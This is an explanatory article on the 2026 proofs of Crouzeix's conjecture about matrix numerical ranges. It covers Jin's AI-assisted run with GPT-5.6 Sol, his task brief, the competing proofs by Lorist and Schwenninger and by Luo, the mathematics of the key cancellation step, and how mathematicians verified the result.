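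The claim that ultrasound led Jin to matrix analysis rests on what he told Townsend, which China Newsweek reported. It is quite believable, since anyone who works with arrays has to handle matrices, and Jin had no obvious reason to make it up. Xinzhiyuan tells the story more dramatically, calling transcranial ultrasound a pain point in Jin's clinical and research work, but it bases its account on Townsend and Greenbaum's essay, so it is not independent confirmation. It also wrongly places Townsend at the University of Washington instead of Cornell, which is a reason to doubt its other details.

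### Whether the theorem helps with ultrasound

None of the press accounts shows that Jin needed the conjecture to get sound through bone, though the coverage could easily give that impression. Even Xinzhiyuan, which tends to play up the story, says the inequality is useful for matrix functions, GMRES and related solvers. The abstract of *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* suggests extending its method to other questions in operator theory, such as those about ring-shaped regions and regions with several holes.

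Jin does not mention ultrasound in the abstract of his February preprint. He does write there about numerical trouble in "boundary-integral discretizations", and engineers use boundary integrals to calculate how sound scatters off objects, including skulls. But the boundary in his preprint is a curve in the complex plane, drawn around the numerical range of a matrix, rather than the surface of the bone, as it would be in acoustics. The two subjects share some mathematics and vocabulary, which might have made it easier to move from one to the other.

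GMRES is the most plausible link. To predict how a particular skull will affect a beam, a researcher can divide the head into small cells and write an equation for the sound pressure in each. At a single frequency, these equations form a very large system of the kind that GMRES solves. The system's matrix A is usually non-normal, because sound leaves the head and does not come back, so Crouzeix's inequality could help predict how many steps GMRES needs.

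The numerical range must not contain zero, but for sound waves it often does. In a model without absorption, x\*Ax is positive for some patterns of pressure that stay inside the head, which vary more rapidly from place to place than sound of that frequency would, and negative for others, which vary more slowly. Because the numerical range is convex and contains both positive and negative numbers, it also contains zero. Adding absorption moves the range away from zero, but perhaps not very far. Researchers usually transform the system first to make GMRES converge faster, and for some of these transformed systems the inequality may well give a useful limit.

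Even then, the improvement on the 2017 constant would make little difference. If each step of the solver halves the error bound, the better constant saves about a quarter of a step. If each step lowers the bound by only 10 percent, the better constant saves less than two steps in a calculation that could take hundreds.

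## From self-taught mathematics to a sixteen-hour run of GPT-5.6 Sol

Jin came across Crouzeix's conjecture while teaching himself matrix analysis. China Newsweek reports that he told Townsend it fascinated him because the statement is fairly simple and connects abstract operations on matrices to a shape in the plane. The conjecture is also easy to test on examples. For a 2×2 matrix, one can draw the numerical range, pick a polynomial and compare the two sides of the inequality by hand. A short computer program can do the same for larger matrices.

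Jin did not give the magazine an interview, so what is known about his next steps comes from his emails to Townsend and Greenbaum, his preprints and the files he put online.

### The February preprint

The first dated sign of Jin's interest is the preprint on numerical ranges he posted in February 2026. It is about a tool that specialists had used on the conjecture for years.

Draw a smooth convex curve around W(A). At each point σ on the curve, let n be the complex number of absolute value 1 that points straight outwards. The operator-valued Poisson kernel at that point is the matrix

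P(σ) = Re( n (σI − A)⁻¹ ),

where Re X means the average of X and its conjugate transpose. If W(A) lies inside the curve, P(σ) is positive definite, which means that x\*P(σ)x is a positive number for every vector x other than zero. Integrating a function f against this kernel around the curve gives f(A) plus a second, unwanted term, and the positivity limits how large the sum can be. The method goes back to Bernard and François Delyon's 1999 paper, and Crouzeix and Palencia used it for their 2017 bound.

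Jin studied what happens to the kernel as the curve shrinks onto W(A). Its smallest eigenvalue measures how safely positive it is, and that safety margin disappears. To see why, write Z for σI − A and n̄ for the complex conjugate of n. Then

P(σ) = Z⁻¹ · Re(n̄Z) · (Z⁻¹)\*.

For a vector x of length one, x\*Re(n̄Z)x is the distance from the point x\*Ax to the tangent line at σ. While the curve stays clear of W(A), all these distances are positive. When it touches W(A), at least one of them is zero, and P(σ) then has an eigenvalue of zero too. (If σ is itself an eigenvalue of A, the inverse does not exist and the formula breaks down.)

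The 2×2 matrix with top row (0, 1) and bottom row (0, 0) shows how fast this happens. Its numerical range is the disc of radius 1/2. At every point of a circle of radius r with the same centre, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is (2r − 1)/(2r²). This falls from 0.5 at r = 1 to about 0.28 at r = 0.6, less than 0.04 at r = 0.51, and zero at r = 1/2.

This result concerns the tool and did not lower the constant in Crouzeix's inequality, but it suggests that Jin had found the relevant literature more than five months before the proof. His abstract of 11 February credits the method to the Delyons and Crouzeix, and the one he posted two days earlier mentions spectral-set bounds, the family of results to which the conjecture belongs. The same kernel, up to a positive factor, reappears in *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set*, where Jin again draws curves slightly outside W(A) and shrinks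 them. The vanishing margin is harmless in that argument because his bound for each curve only requires the kernel to be nonnegative.

Still, the February preprint was probably more a way for Jin to learn than a first part of the proof. Jin doesn't cite it among the 45 references in the 7 August version.

It is also hard to tell how much of the February work was Jin's own. China Newsweek mentions the preprint in a single sentence and does not report whether he used AI for it. Language models could probably help with this kind of argument by then, so the preprint is weaker evidence of what Jin could do unaided than it would have been a few years earlier. Crouzeix stressed to the magazine that Jin understood the conjecture.

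### A prompt from another problem

Jin did not write his instructions for the July attempt from scratch. He started from the prompt that OpenAI had used to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, according to an essay that Townsend and Greenbaum wrote for *SIAM News*, the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. (Weisstein dates the essay to 15 August, but Chinese news sites were already retelling it on the 13th.)

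The cycle double cover conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines. If removing a single line never cuts the network into more pieces, then, according to the conjecture, some collection of closed loops uses every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, since each edge belongs to two faces.

This has little to do with matrices, so the useful part to borrow was the advice on how to search for a proof. Scientific American reported that OpenAI only had to tell the model not to give up, and joked that the secret was to make it believe in itself. A mathematician writing for Washington University in St. Louis thought such summaries miss the point in Jin's case. Jin had set up something closer to a research group, with many parallel attempts, a record of failed strategies and internal referees.

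The borrowed prompt also helps to date Jin's attempt. OpenAI timed the publication of its proof to the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, which China Newsweek dates to 9 July. Jin posted his proof on 27 July. Unless he saw the prompt earlier, he had about two and a half weeks to adapt it, run the model and write the paper.

### What Jin told the model to do

In his task brief, Jin barred the model from using the web, his past conversations and other projects, and local files. Xinzhiyuan and IT之家 call this a "physical" disconnection, which can't be right, since ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. Xinzhiyuan adds that Jin wanted the model to reason from the axioms without copying old ideas, but it could hardly do that, because a language model is trained on a large amount of published mathematics and the finished proof builds on the 2017 work.

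The ban also meant that the model could not look up the conjecture, find it listed as open and stop there. It could not find anyone else's proof either, which makes the result easier to interpret.

The commentary from Washington University gives the fullest description of the other instructions:

- The model had to keep several "approach families" going, so that one attractive method would not take over the whole search.
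- It had to drop any approach that only turned the conjecture into a missing lemma of equal difficulty.
- Its agents (copies of the model working on separate parts of the task) had to deliver lemmas, equations, constructions or counterexamples. A report that something looked promising did not count.
- Other agents had to attack each candidate proof, looking for gaps, circular reasoning, unjustified assumptions and false intermediate claims.
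- After an unsuccessful round, the model had to start another one, and it could reopen an abandoned approach only if it had something new to add.
- It could finish only when a complete proof had survived the checks.

The rule about missing lemmas guards against an easy way to fool oneself. Suppose an agent reports that it is enough to prove the inequality for matrices whose eigenvalues are all different. That is true, since every matrix is a limit of such matrices and the inequality carries over to the limit. But the reduction alone is not progress, because the remaining statement is just as strong as the original. Jin's final proof reduces the problem to matrices with different eigenvalues and then gives an argument for those matrices.

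Xinzhiyuan describes a different rule, that an agent could abandon a route only after finding a counterexample. This doesn't fit well with the instruction to drop approaches that lead to an equally hard lemma, since such a lemma may well be true and so have no counterexample. The Washington University account is probably the better guide because it is more specific and closer to the wording of the brief.

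Crouzeix's conjecture suits this kind of checking because many false ideas about it can be refuted quickly. For instance, any intermediate claim that implied a constant of 1.9 would fail on the 2×2 matrix above. An instruction to try different approaches can also be useful here because, according to the commentary, the conjecture is connected to several areas, including convex geometry and the theory of dilations, which studies a matrix as a corner of a larger, better-behaved one.

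The most questionable line in the brief, which the Washington University commentary quotes, told the model to assume that "a complete affirmative proof exists". This was clearly meant to keep the model from truthfully replying that the problem is open, summarising the partial results and stopping. But if the only acceptable ending is a proof, a persistent model may eventually accept an argument with a subtle gap, and if the conjecture is false, every proof it offers will have a gap. The commentator would rather allow three endings: a proof, a counterexample, or a precise description of the obstacle that stopped several independent approaches.

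The assumption was fairly safe for this conjecture, because mathematicians had proved several special cases and Greenbaum and Overton's computer search had found no counterexample. The model's own checks could not entirely rule out a subtle gap, so the later checks by mathematicians and by the Lean proof checker matter a lot.

All of this is advice about method. The published descriptions of the brief include no mathematical hint, such as a suggestion to use the kernel from the February preprint. Jin had also blocked access to his past conversations, so the model could not have picked up his earlier ideas from them. If he steered it towards a particular method, he must have done so in the brief.

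### The sixteen-hour run

Jin gave the brief to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT Work and did not intervene after that. He told Townsend that ChatGPT finally produced the proof in a sixteen-hour run. There is no particular reason to doubt that figure. Yicai Global and the other outlets also report it, but they all seem to have it from Jin by way of Townsend and Greenbaum, so their agreement does not make it more certain.

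Much less is known about what happened during those hours. Xinzhiyuan wrote that the model made, rejected and rebuilt tens of thousands of hypotheses, and IT之家 repeated this the next day. Neither gives a source, and Townsend told China Newsweek that he did not know the details of the run. Even 20,000 hypotheses in sixteen hours would mean a new one about every three seconds. Many agents working in parallel might reach that rate if very small steps counted as hypotheses, but there is no good reason to use the number.

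Ryan O'Loughlin of the University of Reading, who has worked on the conjecture since 2021, gives a more careful explanation of why a long search could help. He thinks the key was to combine the results of different calculations in a suitable way. A person can hardly try every combination, but an AI can try many more in a short time.

It is also slightly unclear how much of the proof came from the run. Townsend says that the run produced the proof, while according to the Washington University commentary it produced the "decisive part". In the version of 7 August, Jin credits ChatGPT with one idea, the step that makes an awkward term cancel, and with help on the exposition, bibliography and typesetting. These accounts are compatible if the model wrote out a complete argument, as the brief required, and Jin listed only the step that was new. He had already stated ChatGPT's role in the first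 version.

By August the text differed from what the model first produced. Jin had added a long discussion of related problems, and he thanks Elijah Winners for suggesting a simplification of the central theorem's proof. Readers who want to see what the model wrote in July need the earlier drafts.

### What the repository records

Jin later uploaded much of this material to GitHub. According to China Newsweek, he included the original task brief and the ChatGPT conversation logs, edited for privacy. IT之家 reports that the repository also contains the final paper, the successive drafts, a Lean version of the proof and a report on the axioms it relies on. The Washington University commentator calls the repository unusually transparent and recommends this level of disclosure as an interim standard.

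The brief is perhaps the most useful item, because other people can reuse it. Readers can use the drafts to trace how the argument changed between the run and the fourth version. The logs are harder to use as evidence, because Jin chose what to remove from them, presumably for good reasons, and ChatGPT normally shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning. An outsider may therefore see the instructions and the resulting proof but not be able to follow the search in between.

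Logs of a successful run also can't show how many failed runs came before it, and no published description of the repository gives a number. Townsend refers to the run that "finally" gave the proof, which may mean there were earlier failed runs or may just be a manner of speaking.

The number of runs matters for judging how reliable the method is. If each run had a 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one proof. Twenty sixteen-hour runs would have fitted into the time available, since they take a little over thirteen days one after another and less in parallel. The proof is equally good whether it came from the first run or the twentieth, but a mathematician trying the method on another problem would like to know whether to expect a result overnight or after two weeks of failures.

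The cost and the number of agents are also unknown. The Washington University commentator worries that long runs on the strongest models will favour well-funded groups, in a subject where researchers used to need little more than a library. Jin was a junior doctor without the support of a mathematics department, which suggests that the tools were within reach of an ordinary user. His case is less encouraging if the run was expensive or if he needed many runs.

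### Townsend's failed attempts

Townsend had more mathematical training than Jin and had been trying for longer, but his year of requests to ChatGPT had produced only flawed or stalled arguments. (Xinzhiyuan puts the number of attempts in the hundreds, again without a source, and has him putting the question to GPT-5.6 throughout the year, although that model was only three weeks old on 30 July.)

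Jin's brief tries to address both kinds of failure. It includes instructions for hostile checking, to catch false proofs before a person has to read them, and for starting new rounds, to get the model past the point where it stalls. Townsend may have failed because he asked in the wrong way, but this doesn't prove it.

Townsend gives more weight to the model. He noticed a clear improvement in mathematics when he moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, and he infers that Jin's route to a proof became possible only around GPT-5.6's release on 9 July. The appearance of two proofs almost together also suggests to him that the new generation had crossed some threshold of mathematical ability.

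The second proof is the best evidence for his view. Lorist and Schwenninger disclosed that they had used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, a version of the same model, on 25 and 26 July. That was before Jin posted anything, and according to Townsend they did not learn of his work until the 28th. They also took a different approach from Jin, using the model as specialists to re-examine the 2017 proof and look for ways to improve it.

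| Who | When | Model | How they used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townsend | the year up to 30 July 2026 | ChatGPT, versions not reported | repeated requests for a proof, which he then checked | errors or stalled arguments |
| Jin | July 2026, exact dates unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol | a long brief, then sixteen hours without intervention | a proof with the constant 2 |
| Lorist and Schwenninger | 25–26 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | a search for improvements to the 2017 proof | a different proof with the constant 2 |

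Both successes involved the same model, so Jin's elaborate brief was apparently not the only way to get a proof out of it. He may still have needed it. Lorist and Schwenninger knew which argument to start from and could judge for themselves whether an idea was worth pursuing. Jin had far less training, and his brief left some of that work to the model.

The case for a threshold has gaps, though. It includes only two successes, and people who tried GPT-5.6 on the conjecture and failed had little reason to announce it. It is also unclear whether Townsend seriously tested the new model. His attempt on 30 July came after its release, but ChatGPT could search the web that day, so it found Jin's preprint and reported that it saw no errors. The ByteDance scientist Luo Qinyu also used GPT-5.6 Sol for a third preprint with a proof, posted on 25 August. This adds little to the case because Jin's work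 was already public and O'Loughlin regards Luo's proof as essentially a reworking of it.

One could test Townsend's explanation by giving GPT-5.5 the same brief and several sixteen-hour runs without web access. GPT-5.5 was released before the proof, so it could not have learned the answer in training. If it failed every time while GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes succeeded, the new model would be the main reason the proof came when it did. The Washington University commentator proposes a related experiment on a new problem, comparing Jin's approach with a version that does not assume the conjecture is true, one that an expert has tailored to the field, and one that spends much of its time looking for counterexamples. Neither Townsend nor the commentator reports that anyone has run such a comparison.

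## How the proof works and which step the model found

Jin, Lorist and Schwenninger, and Luo all start from an identity that Crouzeix and Palencia used for their 2017 bound. Take a function f whose absolute value is at most 1 on W(A), or strictly on a slightly larger convex region. Integrating f against the positive kernel from Jin's February preprint, suitably scaled, gives

f(A) + g(A)\*,

where g is a second function, the companion of f. The whole kernel adds up to 2I, so ‖f(A) + g(A)\*‖ ≤ 2. Because the region is convex, the absolute value of g is also at most 1.

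Crouzeix's conjecture bounds f(A) alone, so the companion g is an obstacle. On a disc it causes little difficulty, because g is constant there, equal to the complex conjugate of f's value at the centre. In the 2×2 example that needs the full factor 2, the companion of f(z) = 2z is zero. On other shapes g usually varies from point to point.

### Where the 2017 bound loses 0.414

Write F for f(A) and G for g(A), and let K be the largest value that ‖F‖ can take for this matrix over all functions f bounded by 1. Ransford and Schwenninger get the bound on K from one line of algebra:

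FF\*FF\* = F(F + G\*)\*FF\* − FGFF\*.

The left side has norm ‖F‖⁴. The first product on the right has norm at most 2K³, since F + G\* contributes at most 2 and the other three factors at most K each. In the last product, FGF is what one gets by putting A into the function f·g·f. That function is also bounded by 1, so FGF has norm at most K, and multiplying by F\* gives at most K². Choosing f so that ‖F‖ is as close to K as possible leads to

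K⁴ ≤ 2K³ + K².

Dividing by K² gives K² ≤ 2K + 1, or (K − 1)² ≤ 2, and therefore K ≤ 1 + √2.

Without the K² the same calculation would give K ≤ 2, so the whole loss comes from the product with G in it. The estimate limits the size of that product but ignores its direction. Let x be the unit vector that F stretches most, write κ for ‖F‖, and let m be the real part of x\*GFx. Testing the inequality ‖F + G\*‖ ≤ 2 on x and on the direction of Fx gives

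κ + m/κ ≤ 2.

If m is zero or positive, κ is at most 2, as the conjecture requires. A negative m allows a larger κ. For the f with the largest norm, m is at least −1, which allows κ to be as large as 1 + √2. Lorist and Schwenninger point out that m is negative for some 3×3 matrices, so the proof cannot be completed by showing that m is never negative.

Ransford and Schwenninger also give a small example in which the loss occurs. Let T have rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and let the region be two separate small discs around its eigenvalues 1 and 0. Let f be 1 on the first disc and −1 on the second, and use −f as the companion. Then f(T) has rows (1, 2) and (0, −1), and its norm is 1 + √2. The matrix f(T) − f(T)\* has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0) and norm 2, so both facts about companions hold. Here fg = −1 everywhere, so m = −1.

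This doesn't contradict Crouzeix's conjecture, because W(T) is convex and can't fit inside two separate discs. But it does mean that a proof needs to use something more about the companion. In the example, the rule that produces companions turns the constant function 1 into −1, whereas the true companion of 1 is 1. Ransford and Schwenninger asked whether adding that one fact would be enough. (They did this work at a workshop on the conjecture at the American Institute of Mathematics, which is probably how IT之家 came to credit a workshop with the 2017 bound itself.)

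*On the Crouzeix ratio for N×N matrices* (2024) had already shown that a constant below 1 + √2 works for matrices of any one fixed size, but not that a single such constant works for all sizes.

### How Jin sets up the problem

*The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* works with all the powers of f together. Jin first replaces A with a nearby matrix B whose eigenvalues are all different, and writes T for f(B). For each complex number w with |w| < 1, he then takes the function

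(1 + wf)/(1 − wf) = 1 + 2wf + 2w²f² + 2w³f³ + …

Its real part is positive wherever |f| ≤ 1. Integrating it against the kernel and halving the result gives a matrix H(w), whose real part is positive too. Since every power of f has its own companion, the identity from 2017 applies to each term of the series, and

H(w) = (I − wT)⁻¹ + R(w).

The first part on the right equals I + wT + w²T² + … and contains all the information we need about T. R(w) collects the companions of all the powers. It is zero at w = 0, but usually has no simple formula elsewhere.

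Jin needs to know only that R(w) is a function of B\*. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the eigenvectors of B, scaled to length one. Multiplying the row sᵢ\* by B\* rescales it, and so does multiplying it by any function of B\*. So sᵢ\*R(w) = rᵢ(w)sᵢ\*, which replaces the unwanted matrix with a single unknown number, rᵢ(w), for each eigenvector.

The positivity of H is useful because of a classical inequality. Choose any points wᵢ in the unit disc and any vectors ξᵢ, and the sum over all pairs i and j of

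ξᵢ\*(H(wᵢ) + H(wⱼ)\*)ξⱼ / (1 − wᵢw̄ⱼ)

is never negative. (The bar over wⱼ means its complex conjugate.) The choice of points and vectors is completely free. Most choices leave the unknown numbers rᵢ in the sum, and then the inequality gives no useful bound on T.

### The step from GPT-5.6 Sol

Jin's disclosure in *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* credits ChatGPT with choosing these points. For each eigenvalue λᵢ of T, the point wᵢ is half the complex conjugate of λᵢ, and its vector is a multiple of sᵢ. There is one more point, at zero, with a vector v chosen to make the unknown numbers cancel.

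With a 1×1 matrix, the unknown number cancels along with nearly everything else, leaving a trivially true statement, so the smallest useful case is 2×2. Suppose T has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and its two unit eigenvectors satisfy s₁\*s₂ = c, with c between 0 and 1. (Inside the region, a non-constant f can only come close to these eigenvalues, but Jin's central theorem allows them, and they keep the fractions simple.) The vector s₁ then goes at the point 1/2, −s₂ at −1/2 and v at 0.

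Now collect everything in the sum that contains an unknown number.

- r₁(1/2) appears multiplied by s₁\*v + 4/3 − 4c/5.
- r₂(−1/2) appears multiplied by −(s₂\*v + 4c/5 − 4/3).
- Both also appear as complex conjugates, multiplied by the conjugates of the same factors.

The 4/3 is 1/(1 − 1/4), and the 4/5 is 1/(1 + 1/4), from the denominators in the inequality. There are two factors to get rid of, and v has two coordinates. Setting v = −t(s₁ − s₂), with

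t = (4/3 − 4c/5)/(1 − c),

makes both factors zero. The unknown numbers drop out however large they are, so there is no need to estimate the companions at all.

Every term that remains is known, and the inequality simplifies to

(8/15)(5 + c)(2 − t) ≥ 0.

Since 5 + c is positive, t can be at most 2, which means c ≤ 5/9, so the two eigenvectors must be at least 56 degrees apart. The norm of such a matrix is √((1 + c)/(1 − c)), so it is at most √3.5, or about 1.87.

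Ransford and Schwenninger's matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, −1) is of this type. Its eigenvectors are 45 degrees apart, so t is about 2.62 and the inequality fails. Jin's argument therefore rules out the matrix that blocked the 2017 method.

| What limits a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and −1 | Largest c | Smallest angle between eigenvectors | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2017 bound | 0.707 | 45° | 2.414 |
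| Crouzeix's inequality | 0.600 | 53° | 2 |
| Jin's inequality in this case | 0.556 | 56° | 1.871 |

Larger matrices work the same way. With n eigenvectors there are n unknown numbers to remove, and v has n coordinates, so some v always removes them all. Elijah Winners suggested simplifying the proof by using the eigenvectors of the auxiliary matrix B here, so that the case where f takes the same value at two different eigenvalues needs no separate argument. The preprint credits earlier work for the kernel and the companions, but it doesn't say whether Jin or the model first thought of using the whole family H(w).

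### From the cancellation to the constant 2

For a matrix of any size, the inequality that survives the cancellation compares two sums:

P = I + T\*T/4 + (T\*)²T²/16 + …

Q = I + T\*T/2 + (T\*)²T²/4 + …

Write Y for Q − P. The inequality is that 4Y − YP − PY is never negative, in the sense that e\*(4Y − YP − PY)e ≥ 0 for every vector e. Suppose P had an eigenvalue α greater than 2, and let e be its unit eigenvector. The inequality then becomes

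2(2 − α) · e\*Ye ≥ 0.

Comparing the two series term by term shows that e\*Ye is at least α − 1, which is positive. But 2 − α is negative, so the product is negative too, which is a contradiction. Every eigenvalue of P is therefore at most 2.

All the terms in P are non-negative, so I + T\*T/4 alone is also at most 2I, and so T\*T ≤ 4I, or ‖T‖ ≤ 2. Letting B approach A and shrinking the region onto W(A) completes the proof.

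The choice of one half gives the smallest bound. Åhag, Czyż and Virtanen (2026) show in *The Complete Crouzeix Conjecture in Dimension Three and the Clouâtre-Ostermann-Ransford Conjecture* that the sampling works for any scale τ between 0 and 1, and their inequality implies ‖T‖² ≤ 1/(τ(1 − τ)). The resulting bound on ‖T‖ is about 2.18 at τ = 0.3, 2.04 at 0.4 and exactly 2 at 0.5, after which it rises again. O'Loughlin told China Newsweek that the new proof was like adjusting the knobs on a machine, because the basic tools stayed the same and only their use changed, a description that fits this step almost literally.

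### Lorist and Schwenninger's shorter proof

Lorist and Schwenninger don't cancel the companions. They treat T as part of a larger operator Q, its dilation. Let V place the original space inside a larger one without changing any lengths, and let V\* bring vectors back. T has a 2-dilation if

Tⁿ = 2V\*QⁿV for n = 1, 2, 3, …,

where Q never makes a vector longer. Such a T obviously has norm at most 2, as one can see from n = 1.

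For T = f(A), the kernel gives almost this. The larger space consists of vector-valued functions on the curve around W(A), and Q multiplies each of them by f. Then 2V\*QⁿV equals Tⁿ plus an error, and the error is the conjugate transpose of gₙ(A), where gₙ is the companion of fⁿ. Lorist and Schwenninger's perturbation lemma shows that the norm of T is still at most 2 provided that

1. a single bound covers the matrices gₙ(A) for every n, and
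2. each gₙ(A) commutes with T, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference.

The second condition holds because both matrices are functions of A. The bound in the first condition can be any size.

To prove the lemma, they follow the number m through all the powers of f. Let mₙ be the real part of x\*gₙ(A)Tⁿx, so that m₁ is the m from the 2017 argument. There is a non-negative number d, the same for every n, such that

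- κm₁ ≤ κ²(2 − κ) − d, and
- mₙ₊₁ ≤ κmₙ + d/(κ(κ − 1)).

If κ were greater than 2, the first inequality would make m₁ so negative that the second inequality would force the later mₙ down without limit. But the mₙ are bounded, because the matrices gₙ(A) and the powers of T are bounded.

Suppose, for example, that κ = 2.2. Then m₁ is at most −0.44, and m₄ has to be below −4.6. The 2017 bound guarantees that no mₙ is below −2.42, so κ can't be 2.2. Values of κ closer to 2 always lead to a contradiction too, but it takes more steps to reach.

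The 2017 proof used only the first power, so it had to allow for the worst possible m₁. The later powers rule out such a negative m₁ when κ is above 2. The idea of using them emerged while Lorist and Schwenninger were working with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. They also mention a looser inspiration, Jean Esterle's short proof of a result on cosine functions, where an algebraic identity similarly turns a rough estimate into a sharp one.

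Crouzeix had nearly all the necessary facts in 2007. That year he showed that the term from the companion has norm at most 9.08, and adding the 2 from the kernel gave his constant of 11.08. With the perturbation lemma, the same rough estimate is enough to get the constant 2. Lorist and Schwenninger also don't need the bound of 1 on the companion, which was the important new ingredient in 2017.

Despite their different notation, Jin's proof and the dilation proof both use all the powers of f, which Jin combines into one series in w. Both also depend on the kind of matrix the companion gives, but not on its exact size. The dilation proof is shorter and needs no auxiliary matrix with distinct eigenvalues.

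### Luo's two proofs

Luo (2026) gives the third set of proofs in *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem*, which combines two arguments he first released separately. Both use the same kernel as the other proofs. Luo replaces f with a function whose absolute value is 1 everywhere on the boundary, without changing f(A), and studies the vector that f(A) stretches most.

In the first argument he groups the boundary points by the value that f takes there. Fourier analysis then removes most of the companion terms, leaving a sequence of numbers that would have to grow without limit if the norm were above 2. In the second argument he keeps the boundary points separate and builds a sum of squares, which can't be negative. If the norm were 2 or more, that sum plus another non-negative quantity would equal zero, which is impossible because at least one of the two is positive. This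 argument also rules out a norm of exactly 2 for a non-constant f of this kind on a region strictly larger than W(A).

O'Loughlin describes Luo's work as a reworking of Jin's. The first argument partly supports this description, because it uses 1/(1 − wf), with w on the unit circle, and Jin's series is built from the same expression.

But Luo's work looks at least as close to Lorist and Schwenninger's. The sequence in both of his arguments is their sequence mₙ under another name. The second argument also uses the same differences, κmₙ − mₙ₊₁, and adds them up with the same weights. Luo states that he didn't use either of the earlier theorems, and his proof that the sum is non-negative is different. So it seems fair to call the overall strategy a "reworking", though probably not of Jin's proof alone.

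### When the constant is exactly 2

The 7 August version of Jin's preprint already applied the method to other regions. For example, if neither A nor its inverse stretches any vector by more than a factor R, the constant 2 also works on the ring between the circles of radius 1/R and R. For a disc with N separate round holes, Jin gets a constant of N + 1 under suitable conditions on A, but leaves open whether it is the best possible.

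His next preprint, *Rigidity at the Extremal Crouzeix Constant*, posted on 1 September 2026, is about which matrices need the full factor of 2. Jin proved that a matrix can need it only if its numerical range is a disc. If the numerical range is any other shape, such as an ellipse or a triangle, a smaller constant works, though that constant depends on the matrix.

The proof starts from Lorist and Schwenninger's argument instead of Jin's own. If the norm is exactly 2, every inequality in their lemma must be an equality, which greatly restricts f. Jin shows that f must then be a ratio of two polynomials, and that the boundary of W(A) is the set of points where |f| = 1. From this he deduces that the boundary is an algebraic curve, then that it is a conic, and finally that it is a circle. The result explains a pattern in Greenbaum and Overton's computer experiments, where the search kept settling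 on examples that needed the factor 2 and had discs as their numerical ranges.

Åhag and colleagues add that every matrix with a full set of eigenvectors, perpendicular or not, has a constant strictly below 2. They also show that if ‖f(A)‖ is at least 2 − ε for a small ε, then f(A) is within 8√ε of a matrix that contains, as a separate block, the original 2×2 example multiplied by 2. The 2×2 example is therefore essentially the only way to get near the factor 2.

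### The abstract version

In 2023, Raphaël Clouâtre, Maëva Ostermann and Thomas Ransford had proposed a version of the conjecture without matrices' numerical ranges or any geometry. It starts with a collection of functions that one can add and multiply, and a rule θ that turns each function into a matrix while preserving sums and products. A second rule, α, gives every function a companion and turns 1 into 1. Their conjecture was that if

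½(θ(f) + θ(α(f))\*)

always has norm at most 1 for functions f bounded by 1, then θ(f) has norm at most 2. Crouzeix's conjecture is the case in which θ puts A into f.

Jin proved this when the matrices θ(f) all share a full set of eigenvectors, and Lorist and Schwenninger proved a related statement under a stronger positivity condition. Badea and colleagues settled the whole conjecture on 1 September, using Lorist and Schwenninger's perturbation lemma. Their theorem also covers infinite-dimensional spaces and allows any fixed bound on the companions. It answers Ransford and Schwenninger's 2017 question by showing that it is enough for the companion of 1 to be 1.

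### The complete version

Crouzeix had also proposed a stronger, "complete" version of his conjecture in 2007. It replaces the single polynomial with a grid F of polynomials. Putting a number z into every polynomial gives a matrix F(z), and putting in A gives a larger block matrix F(A). The complete conjecture is that, for grids of every size, ‖F(A)‖ is at most twice the largest value of ‖F(z)‖ for z in W(A).

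A theorem that Vern Paulsen published in 1984 implies that, if the complete version holds, some change of coordinates turns A into a matrix for which the constant 1 works, and this change stretches no direction more than twice as much as any other.

Neither of the first two proofs extends directly to grids. Functions of the same matrix A commute, but grids of such functions generally don't, so the second condition of Lorist and Schwenninger's lemma fails.

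Åhag and colleagues got as far as 3×3 matrices, in a preprint first posted in August. They extended Jin's sampling from one complex variable to several, which gave the constant 2 for grids with only one row or one column. They then showed that any counterexample must include a grid with at least two rows and two columns, and that the number of rows plus the number of columns can't exceed the size of A. Two plus two is four, so there is no room for a counterexample among 3×3 matrices. (The 2×2 case was already known.)

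They also found that the result doesn't extend to more general collections in which the order of multiplication matters, because a complete form of Clouâtre, Ostermann and Ransford's conjecture is false for them. Their counterexample has a norm of at least 2.002. It doesn't affect Crouzeix's own complete conjecture, because functions of a single matrix A commute before being arranged in grids.

OpenAI proved the complete version for matrices of every size in two preprints dated 23 and 26 September. Looi (2026) cites both in *A short proof of the complete Crouzeix inequality in dimension three*. OpenAI included the theorem in its October release of AI-generated mathematics, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists it there with a Lean proof that also covers infinite-dimensional spaces. Badea and colleagues had still described the problem as open on 1 September.

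Looi's proof for 3×3 matrices, dated 31 October, is now a special case, but it is only a few pages long. He finished an earlier version in the first days of August and sent it to several colleagues that month, so he and Åhag's group seem to have reached the 3×3 case at about the same time.

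## How the proof was checked and who deserves the credit

On 30 July, ChatGPT sent Townsend a link to Jin's preprint and reported finding no errors in it. This was weak evidence, since he had spent a year catching mistakes in ChatGPT's own proofs of the same conjecture. He skimmed the paper, saw no obvious problem and began to check the mathematics himself.

He reworked the argument with pen and paper and ran some numerical tests, according to China Newsweek. He spent several hours expanding the step that makes the unknown companion terms cancel. He found that the cancellation worked, and it seemed slightly magical to him.

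Numerical tests suit this step unusually well because it involves a cancellation. Someone can pick random eigenvectors, put random values in place of the unknown numbers and add up the terms that contain them. The total should be zero to about fifteen digits, and a wrong formula would almost certainly give a visibly different total on the first try. For a theorem about all matrices, a computer test normally shows only that the theorem has not failed yet. The magazine does not report exactly what Townsend tested.

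Once he was about 90 percent sure, he wrote to Greenbaum and several other colleagues to ask them to check the proof separately. They checked it in different ways and all accepted it. Crouzeix, an emeritus professor at the University of Rennes, also worked through it from the beginning. On 20 August he told the magazine by email that he was very satisfied to see his conjecture become a theorem.

Crouzeix and Greenbaum had written papers together on the subject for years and presumably hoped the conjecture was true, so they were not neutral referees. But they also knew where earlier attempts had gone wrong, and few people were better qualified to find a gap in the proof.

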